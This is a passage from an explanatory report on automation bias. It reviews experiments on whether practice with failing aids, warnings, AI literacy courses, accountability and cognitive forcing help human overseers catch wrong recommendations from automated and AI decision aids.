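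The benefit also comes almost entirely from students who met the second failure soon after the first. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups with and without the early failure differed by only one student. The groups are too small to establish that the protection wore off, but the totals are not good evidence that it lasted.

The effect of an early failure on errors is uncertain, but its effect on checking lasted to the end of the longer, two-hour session. Students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who hadn't, and the gap did not shrink noticeably over the session.

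Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six hadn't opened everything they needed. Four had opened everything but couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't clearly explain why.

Among people who had seen only correct diagnoses from the aid, the share who then followed a wrong one was about 74% in the missed-alarm study, 43% in the first 2012 experiment and 20% in the second. These differences are about as large as the effect of the training. The 20% may be so low because the 88 students had to pass a 45-minute test of finding faults by hand before they could take part. People who are good at the task unaided may notice more easily when the aid is wrong, so practice at the underlying job could matter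 as much as practice with failures, though the Berlin experiments did not compare the two.

### How long trust and checking take to recover

Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for a single wrong one.

This may look like an overreaction. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research on algorithm aversion in which a few visible errors reduced trust by more than the evidence justified. But a careful observer would also recover slowly. A simple rule for estimating how often something works, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is:

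$$\text{estimated reliability} = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{trials} + 2}$$

After ten correct diagnoses, the estimate is 11/12, or about 92%. One failure reduces it to 11/13, or about 85%, and it takes another 11 correct diagnoses to get back to 92%. In general, someone who has seen *n* successes and then one failure needs *n* + 1 further successes to return to the earlier estimate. A trust rating isn't a probability, so we can't compare the two exactly, but needing 20 successes is not obviously irrational.

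Students kept checking the aid's diagnoses even as their trust in it recovered. This combination is useful because the aid was usually right, and students could benefit from it without accepting each diagnosis unchecked. It also means an organisation can't judge whether training has worn off by asking people how much they trust the software.

We know little about whether the effects of this practice last beyond the first few hours. The missed-alarm test took place on the same day as training with the aid, and the longest session in the 88-student experiment lasted two hours. Sauer and colleagues waited a week before testing and found that differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the test. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects of experience normally develop over months and years at work. Because of learned carelessness, we would expect the effects of training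 to fade somewhat in jobs that provide few errors to learn from, which is one reason to consider planting known errors in daily work.

Most of the participants were engineering students, whom the Berlin researchers paid €40 to €70. Their technical background resembles that of control-room staff, but they had no careers at stake and had known the system for only a few days. A nurse or benefits officer would have less time to examine each case and less reason to investigate every alert.

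*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, states in its abstract that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is too strong if it means that training can't make such errors less common, though it is right that training doesn't eliminate them. Some people in every experiment still followed wrong diagnoses after experiencing system failures.

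### Debugging an AI's advice

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a similar approach with machine-learning advice. The 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed there. For each review, participants recorded their own answer, saw the AI's answer with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and then gave a final answer. They judged ten reviews before the training and ten after, and the AI gave the correct answer for eight in each set.

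The training was a debugging exercise with eight further reviews. Participants corrected misleading highlights and said whether the AI's answer was right, then learned what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback. The researchers expected the exercise to teach participants when to believe the AI.

The exercise did not teach people to check. Among those who did it, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. They became less willing to switch to good advice (relative AI reliance fell from 38% to 30%) and no better at resisting bad advice (relative self-reliance went from 64% to 61%).

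There is no sign that the exercise helped, but it may not have caused the decline, because the changes did not differ significantly between the trained groups and the control group. People may have grown tired or more sure of themselves.

Participants' low opinion of the AI and the high error rate in the exercise could explain this. Before the training, participants guessed that the AI had been right about six times in ten, when the true figure was eight, and they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. The exercise then showed them an AI that was wrong in four cases out of eight, which was unlikely to correct their underestimate.

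The other difference from the Berlin simulator is that participants had no decisive evidence to consult. Students in the simulator could check a diagnosis against the nitrogen reading, whereas participants who doubted the AI's verdict on a hotel review could only reread the review with some guidelines about what fake reviews tend to look like. When people have no evidence they can interpret, practising with failures can only change how readily they reject advice.

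To study first impressions, He and colleagues showed some participants the AI's mistakes first and others its successes first. Among those who saw the mistakes first, relative AI reliance fell from 43% to 29%. In the group that saw successes first, 14 of 60 people later reached at least 80% accuracy without agreeing with the AI every time, compared with nine of 58 in the group that saw mistakes first and 11 of 57 in the control group. None of these differences was statistically significant. Starting with successes is a sensible precaution for trainers, but this experiment doesn't establish that it works.

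### When people use the system less

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how much seeing an AI tool fail discourages people from using it. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool drew it correctly.

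The average bid was 27 cents for people who had seen one failure, 24 cents for three and 21 cents for five. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have paid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. Some caution was reasonable, because success also depended on how well participants wrote their instructions. But participants gave too little weight to how often the tool failed. The average bid fell by only six cents between one failure and five, when the tool's record would have justified a fall of 20. Those who had seen only one failure undervalued the tool most.

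Whether the tool had failed on simple or complicated diagrams also made no clear difference to the bids. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more. An overseer needs to know where a system fails as well as how often, and people in this experiment showed no sign of acting on where the tool had failed.

Participants could not inspect the new diagrams before paying, so they could protect themselves against errors only by using the tool less, whereas the Berlin students could check. Students who had met an early failure opened more readings but did not take noticeably longer to deal with correct diagnoses, so better checking need not slow the work down. Students who had met missed alarms opened about a third more readings per minute when the aid gave no alarm, and Bahner and colleagues did not report whether the students' other tasks suffered. The Berlin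 papers also don't report whether practice made students reject more correct diagnoses, the side effect an employer would most want to know about.

### Trainees have to find out that the system was wrong

Working with a faulty system teaches people little if they don't discover its mistakes. In the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot that had been wrong in every earlier conversation was as persuasive as one that had always been right, unless participants learned the correct answers. In the life-support simulator, by contrast, a wrong repair left the fault in place, so students got feedback without anyone telling them they were wrong.

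Feedback doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways it can fail. People may not change their opinion of the AI at all, they may change it too little, or they may change it and still rely on the AI as before. A trainer who measured only behaviour could not tell which had happened. Someone who hasn't changed their opinion may need clearer evidence of the AI's errors, while someone who has changed it but behaves as before may need to know what to do differently in doubtful cases.

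Trainers also have to decide how many errors to include. At the insurer, where 2% of recommendations are wrong, an exercise with 50 realistic claims would contain one error on average, and about 36% of trainees would see none. Putting ten errors into the 50 claims would give everyone plenty of practice, but trainees might leave believing that the software is wrong a fifth of the time. The natural solution is to tell trainees that the exercise contains extra errors and give them the true rate. However, they might not believe the stated rate over their own experience, given how the Berlin students treated the warning about wrong diagnoses.

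## Do warnings, briefings and AI literacy courses work?

Practice with a failing system takes a simulator and several hours of staff time. A manager needs only a few minutes to warn people that the software makes mistakes, so a warning might be a better use of resources even if it is much less effective than practice.

### Explaining automation bias to students

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested a briefing with 144 students on the same flight task as in the 1999 experiment. The monitoring aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives, and the students again heard that it could fail. They then received one of three sets of instructions, which Skitka sets out in her report to NASA:

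| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| You must check every directive | 3.31 |
| You must check every directive, because people tend to rely too much on such aids (with an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them) | 2.59 |

Some students also saw the word "Verify" beside each directive, which made no difference.

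Later papers disagree about whether the briefing worked. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, write that briefed students did better than the others, while *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* says that instructions can't prevent automation bias. The original results partly support both claims. Briefed students followed about a third fewer wrong directives than those given standard instructions, but they still followed 43%. The briefing had no measurable effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all groups.

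Even the effect on commission errors is less certain than reported, because the published statistics are inconsistent. Skitka reports F = 12.80 for the difference between the three groups, which would practically rule out chance, but the averages and standard deviations in the same paragraph imply an F of only about 3.8. The variance between the groups, which is used to calculate F, is about 12.6, so the paper may give the wrong number. With the lower F, the briefing still outperforms the standard instructions, but its advantage over telling students that they must check could easily be due to chance.

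The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect on omission errors. A one-third reduction would have been about 0.6 errors, and groups of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 or more. Still, briefings probably help less with omissions. A wrong directive gives the student something to check at a particular moment, but when the aid misses an event, nothing on the screen prompts them to look, so they have to watch the gauges for the whole session.

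We also can't tell whether the briefed students checked more or had just become suspicious of the aid, because Skitka does not report how many correct directives each group followed.

### Do two people check better than one?

In the same experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed the buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped watch for events and worked through up to 75 multiplication problems. The pairs did no better than the solo students on either kind of error.

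If two people each miss 40% of events and watch independently, together they should miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Even this experiment would probably have detected a gap that wide, which suggests that the partners weren't watching independently. The co-pilots were busy with their sums, and people also tend to make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites earlier research in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. An organisation that adds a second reviewer may therefore get much less protection than two independent checks would give, especially if each reviewer assumes that the other is checking.

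Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) ran a parallel experiment, *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, with 48 airline pilots in a NASA simulator. All the pilots flew in crews of two, and they still made the errors that solo pilots had made in earlier research. Neither a briefing on automation bias nor prompts to verify had a detectable effect. With only 24 crews, the researchers could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one the students showed, but this leaves no evidence that the briefing works on professionals.

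Telling people to check may not help much if they believe they already have. After a false engine-fire message, some of the pilots remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. Mosier and colleagues also found that a crew's performance on a control flight was one of the best predictors of its performance on later flights, so differences between crews lasted at least through the session, whatever instructions they had received.

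A briefing could still pay for itself. Suppose the students' error rates applied at the insurer, with 20 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 claims. Briefed assessors would follow about nine of them instead of 13, saving roughly €2,100. To catch those extra errors, they would have to open about 260 more files, at a cost of €1,300. The insurer would be about €800 better off per 1,000 claims while the effect lasted. The students took part in only one session, so we don't know how long that would be.

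### Warning people who choose job applicants

Kupfer and colleagues tested warnings on a task closer to office work and recorded what people looked at. They asked 93 participants, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters. A dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants had up to ten minutes per job to pick the best five.

The researchers had planted three errors for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by clicking from the ranking to the applicants' pages.

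One group read only a description of the dashboard. A second group also read that an AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems could make errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. A third group instead read that European data-protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

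Kupfer and colleagues measured verification by the time people spent, the clicks they made and the pages they visited at each level of the dashboard. The table shows the number of pages with detailed information about applicants, along with the quality of the decisions:

| | Description only | Error warning | Responsibility reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
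| Detailed pages visited, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning seems to have made people look at more detail, but only four of the 18 comparisons between the warned group and the description-only group were statistically significant. In the first job, the warned group spent about half as long on the applicants' overview pages (121 seconds against 234), so the warning may have changed where people looked more than how much they looked. The number of detailed pages people opened had a standard deviation of 9 to 12 within each group, so people given the same instructions differed from one another by more than the warning changed the average.

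The warned group did not choose significantly better applicants, but the extra checking may still have helped. Participants who visited a larger number of detailed pages tended to choose better, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job. If that correlation is causal, the extra pages should have improved the warned group's choices by about a quarter of an applicant. The actual difference for the first job was 0.29, which is too small to distinguish from chance with this many participants. Every group also averaged more than four out of five, so the task was fairly easy and left little room for improvement.

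Warned participants rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. This could be a sign of overconfidence, but it may partly be an accurate report of having checked more, because two of the four statements in the rating were about whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked.

The responsibility reminder did not clearly change checking or decisions, even though participants who read it reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, so a reminder would add little. In both this experiment and Skitka's, telling people that they had to verify had little effect, while explaining that errors happen seemed to have more. If that pattern is real, a compliance notice that cites the law but doesn't describe the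 software's mistakes is probably a poor way to get staff to check.

### Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

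The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the answers.

Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If the rest never saw the wrong advice, the loss on the flawed cases among those who did would be about 40 points.

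The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. The correct final diagnosis earned 18 points and most other correct items earned one, according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration. The plan in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gave the final diagnosis only two points. Since the errors affected the final diagnosis more than the overall score, the two-point weighting would probably have produced a smaller gap.

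The trial is good evidence that doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice after a substantial course. It doesn't show how much the course helped, because all the doctors had taken it. An untrained group might also have lost 14 points, or might have lost 30.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that any wrong information would have this effect. A doctor who consults a textbook with a misprint will also make more mistakes, and we wouldn't call that automation bias. This is a fair objection to the interpretation, because the trial compared right and wrong advice that both came from an AI. Sánchez describes an experiment that also supports the objection, in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they attributed it to an AI or a human expert.

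Doctors accepting wrong recommendations is a concern for a hospital whatever the cause, but the cause affects what the hospital should teach them. If doctors defer to any confident source, a course about language models may be too narrow, and they might benefit more from practice at testing a proposed diagnosis against the patient's symptoms.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice at all. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the same research group enrolled 60 physicians who had received AI training and gave half of them access to a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it, and both groups took about the same time per case.

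Both groups had received the training, so the trial measured the benefit of having a language model, not of the training. The paper's conclusion that there is a "critical need for AI education" therefore doesn't follow from its results. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors did with its help, so even after training, doctors must have rejected some good suggestions or failed to get them from the model. A course that only made doctors more suspicious could make this worse.

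In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 US physicians without specific training in writing prompts scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one. They did far better without the model than the physicians in the Pakistani trial did, so they had less to gain from it. The difference between the two trials' results could reflect the doctors, the cases or the training, so comparing them does not give a reliable estimate of the value of training.

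The 20-hour course evidently also left room for improvement. In the same group's later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, on-screen cues about accuracy raised the scores of 72 AI-trained physicians by 7.6 points.

### Trials that randomise the training

To find out what a course achieves, researchers have to give it to some people at random and withhold it from others. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru did this in 2025 with a short AI literacy lesson for pupils in their last year of secondary school. The pupils solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. One group first read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it properly.

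Pupils adopted wrong suggestions 52% of the time. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make them ignore more of the correct suggestions. The text apparently made pupils more sceptical without making them better at spotting errors. A short text is a much weaker treatment than a 20-hour course, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from longer courses.

Tutorials about a particular system have had somewhat better results. In 2022 Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin randomly assigned people to different tutorials on machine learning before they made decisions with a model's help. An interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task but had no effect on people who were bad at it, probably because knowing that a model is sometimes wrong is of little use to people who can't recognize its mistakes.

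The same tutorial can help some people and harm others. In a 2023 experiment with 249 participants, Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju used a tutorial that showed people the AI could be wrong and helped them judge their own competence. Participants who had overestimated their own performance came to rely on the AI more appropriately, but the tutorial may have had the opposite effect on those who had underestimated theirs. An organisation could therefore see no average change even if some staff improved and others got worse.

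Another approach is to teach the underlying task. In 2020 Vivian Lai, Han Liu and Chenhao Tan gave people tutorials on the patterns that distinguish fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. The tutorials improved performance with and without AI assistance. The debugging exercise by He and colleagues used the same kind of task but showed no sign of helping. The comparison across experiments is rough, but it suggests that reviewers may benefit more from learning what a fake review looks like than from learning that the AI makes mistakes.

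### Does general debiasing training last and transfer?

The best evidence that a single training session can have lasting effects comes from research on human judgement in general. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported two experiments in which people either watched an instructional video or played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback. The training covered six biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

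Immediately after the training, the games had reduced participants' bias scores by at least 32% and the videos by at least 19%. At least two months later, the reductions were still at least 24% for the games and 19% for the videos. Participants also improved on types of problem that the training had not covered. The larger immediate effect of the games suggests that practice with feedback adds to the benefit of explanation.

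However, these were tests of bias, and people may do better on a test because they recognise what it is testing. In a 2019 study, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge hid the test to avoid this problem. They gave similar training to 290 graduate students, who also had to solve a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students did not know that the case was connected to the training. Those who had already been trained were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, which confirmed the initial hypothesis. The course schedule, rather than a random draw, determined whether students had the training before or after the case, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

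This kind of training could plausibly help overseers, because an operator who sees a recommendation first may treat it as a hypothesis and look only for evidence that supports it. But neither study gave people recommendations from software. Even if the training makes operators read the file more critically, it might do nothing for those who never open it.

### Knowledge, skill and the habit of looking

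A course can teach people that they tend to over-trust software, make them better at finding its errors, or get them to look for errors routinely. Researchers have usually measured only some of these:

| Method | Knowledge of the bias or of the system's errors | Skill at finding errors | Looking at the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing on automation bias | Taught directly | Not measured separately; students made fewer commission errors | Not recorded |
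| Warning about errors in the hiring dashboard | Increased | No clear change | Increased on some measures during one session |
| Reminder of legal responsibility | No information about errors | No clear change | No clear change |
| 20-hour AI literacy course | Taught, but effect unknown | Effect unknown | Effect unknown |
| Short text about ChatGPT | Taught directly | No improvement; more good advice rejected | Not recorded |
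| Tutorial on a particular model | Taught directly | Better reliance, but only among people good at the task | Not recorded |
| Tutorial on fake reviews | Not the aim | Improved | Not recorded |
| General debiasing training | Taught for other biases | Better judgement, not tested on software errors | Not tested with software |
| Practice with failures | Learned from experience | Mixed results | Increased for up to two hours |

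Knowledge is the easiest of these to provide, but operators often already have it. The pilots in Aviation Today's account knew that one message was not enough to diagnose an engine fire, so a lecture would have taught them nothing new. They needed to look at the other indicators when the message appeared.

None of the studies of warnings or AI courses tested whether staff form a habit of looking at the files that lasts after they forget the warning. An organisation could test this by randomly assigning staff to take a course now or in six months, then comparing how many files the two groups open over the following weeks. It would also need to place known errors among the real cases, because opening more files would not show that staff had become better at reading them.

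## How much depends on working conditions rather than the person?

An employer can change the job instead of trying to change the operator through practice, warnings or courses. For example, it can hold people accountable for mistakes or make it easier to correct the software. If researchers assign people to such conditions at random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the conditions rather than the people.

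One result from the 1999 flight experiment suggests that an operator's opinion of the software doesn't fully explain whether they follow it. According to Skitka, students guessed that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Perhaps the joystick task took up their attention, or perhaps they had little at stake in being right.

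### Being answerable for accuracy

In this research, accountability means expecting to justify one's performance to someone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested its effect on 181 participants in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions verified more and made fewer errors than those who were not accountable. Participants who were accountable for speed did not show these improvements.

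The participants answerable for accuracy may have checked more carefully because they would have to defend their decisions, or because they had learned which of several competing goals mattered most. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's research on goal-setting suggests that a clear, demanding goal can raise effort by itself, so the instruction to be accurate might have been enough. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a group with the same goal but nobody to answer to. Skitka's briefing experiment came close to this, and found that telling students they must check every directive made little difference. That is slight evidence against the idea that a clear goal is enough.

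The difference matters to an employer because setting a goal takes almost no effort, while real accountability requires someone to review decisions and ask about them.

A smaller experiment also found a benefit from accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates used an automated aid to tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80%, but this difference disappeared among participants who were held accountable.

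Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* (1998) that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots may already feel accountable for everything that happens in a cockpit, even a simulated one, so an experimenter can add little. Imposed accountability may therefore help most in jobs where staff currently have none, such as approving software recommendations that nobody later reviews.

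However, the pilots differed in how accountable they felt, whatever the experimenters had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that students and pilots who saw themselves as accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation. Feeling accountable might make people careful, or careful people might be more inclined to feel accountable. If the second is true, the feeling would be closer to a personal disposition than to a working condition.

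### When the job rewards something else

People held accountable for speed have no particular reason to catch errors. The same problem arises when an employer wants overseers to prevent discrimination but pays them for something else. A large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows how this can happen, although it aimed to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination.

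For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a five-minute adding task and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had got more sums right, and bankers earned more if the borrower had repaid more.

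About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers explained the difference and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which was discriminatory. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. Their oversight therefore did not prevent the generic AI from introducing discrimination against women.

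But the professionals didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants differed by two points, they chose the applicant it graded higher only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. This low reliance makes the equal treatment of the two AIs less informative, because people who mostly ignore the advice have little opportunity to distinguish between good and bad advisers.

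The pay also gave the professionals a reason to accept unfair recommendations, because most of them would have earned more by following either AI every time than they did by making their own choices. The experiment paid overseers for picking high performers and warned them about discrimination, so it doesn't show what they would do if preventing discrimination were their job.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also reports that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness". This finding comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, not from the choices of the 1,411 participants. The volunteers saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned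 out well. A sample of 13 volunteers can't establish how common these views are, but what they described is plausible. An employee who notices that a recommendation is unfair may still accept it if they think the company would want them to.

### When correcting the software takes work

Overriding a recommendation often takes more effort than accepting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the effect of this extra work with 2,784 online participants. For each of ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, participants had to mark a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted as correct or incorrect. The researchers scored the last seven tables, for which four of the figures were wrong.

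Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. They made fewer corrections than those who only had to click. They accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the right ones, so their accuracy was no lower. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

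In signal-detection terms, the extra work seems to have shifted people's threshold for rejecting a figure without much changing their ability to tell correct figures from incorrect ones. An insurer that made assessors write half a page to justify each override could expect a similar shift.

The effort of checking also affects whether people get the evidence at all. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* draws on five studies with 731 participants and argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an AI's explanation. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced over-reliance only when using them to check the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. An employer who wants more checking may therefore do better to put the relevant page of the file beside the recommendation than to ask staff to be more diligent.

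Paying for accuracy made no clear difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. That chance was worth about 7.5 pence to an average participant, on top of £1.95 for the task, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of larger rewards.

Money also can't help people who don't know what an error looks like. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, but only 31% of those that broke the rules about which emissions count. This 51-percentage-point gap is far larger than the effect of any condition the researchers varied.

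It is unclear whether experts doing their own work are much less affected by all this than online participants reading emissions tables. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data and make decisions. Experts in a field can often decide from the raw data, so they need the AI's explanations less. But the studies had conflicting results on whether such experts show automation bias, even when the AI had the same role of suggesting one answer for the person to accept or reject. Ziadeh and Knoche blame many of the contradictions in this research on vague task descriptions, studies without a realistic context and too little testing with the system's intended users. Until researchers give the same experts both realistic and artificial tasks, an organisation shouldn't assume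 that its specialists are safe from automation bias because the work is familiar.

### Making people answer first

Employers can also build cognitive forcing into the procedure. The best-known early success is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

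The researchers tried three forms of forcing. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. The results come from 199 people, and the table combines the three forms of forcing because they did not differ significantly:

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
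|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing procedures recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its suggestion. But they made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals, so participants must have lost some of the benefit of correct suggestions. Participants also disliked the procedures, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. That could be a problem in a job where staff can find ways round them.

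Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Some saw only part of the AI's explanation, so they had to work out the rest. This reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the full solution worked better. Making people do more of the thinking evidently does not always work better than giving them something they can easily check.

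### The heart-sound experiment

The trial in which physicians classified heart sounds while their AI deteriorated also tested cognitive forcing. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, told all 48 participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they listened to each recording. The other half had to listen, classify the sound and rate their confidence before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their answer.

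The AI was right 90%, 60%, 50% and finally 0% of the time across four blocks of ten recordings. Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

This result doesn't establish that answering first does harm. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.037), but each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. With a margin that wide, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

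The physicians' recorded first answers are more informative than the comparison between the groups. Their accuracy before seeing the AI's recommendation did not decline significantly from block to block, but their accuracy afterwards did. As the AI got worse, they must have been abandoning correct answers in favour of its recommendations. They had already listened to the evidence and reached a conclusion, so a failure to examine the evidence can't explain these errors.

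Their confidence may explain more. Physicians who answered first became less sure of their own first answers as the experiment went on, even though those answers were about as good as before. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's reported 96% accuracy made physicians doubt themselves when they disagreed with it. Someone who has just committed to an answer and believes the AI is nearly always right may see ten disagreements as ten mistakes of their own.

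This may also be why forcing worked better with pictures of meals. The AI's mistakes there were missed ingredients that were visible on the plate, so people who looked for themselves could be fairly sure of what they saw. Heart sounds are harder to judge, and the physicians rated their own ability to interpret them at an average of only 3 out of 5. Forcing makes people form a view, but they also need a reason to keep it when the computer's answer differs from theirs.

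Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. Either the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. When the AI was working well, it was 90% accurate and the physicians using it scored 81%, so they missed the first standard. Once the AI deteriorated, they did better than it did but worse than they did unaided. An organisation needs to decide which of these failures it most wants to avoid, because a procedure that stops people relying on a failing AI could also make them reject more good advice from a working one.

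### Showing people which cases to check

A more successful trial gave doctors information about individual recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. All had at least ten hours of training in using large language models. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

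The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as a percentage and a traffic light rating the accuracy of each recommendation. The researchers averaged these ratings from three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. This figure is an average over all six cases. If the cues helped only with the three flawed recommendations, the gain on those was about 15 points.

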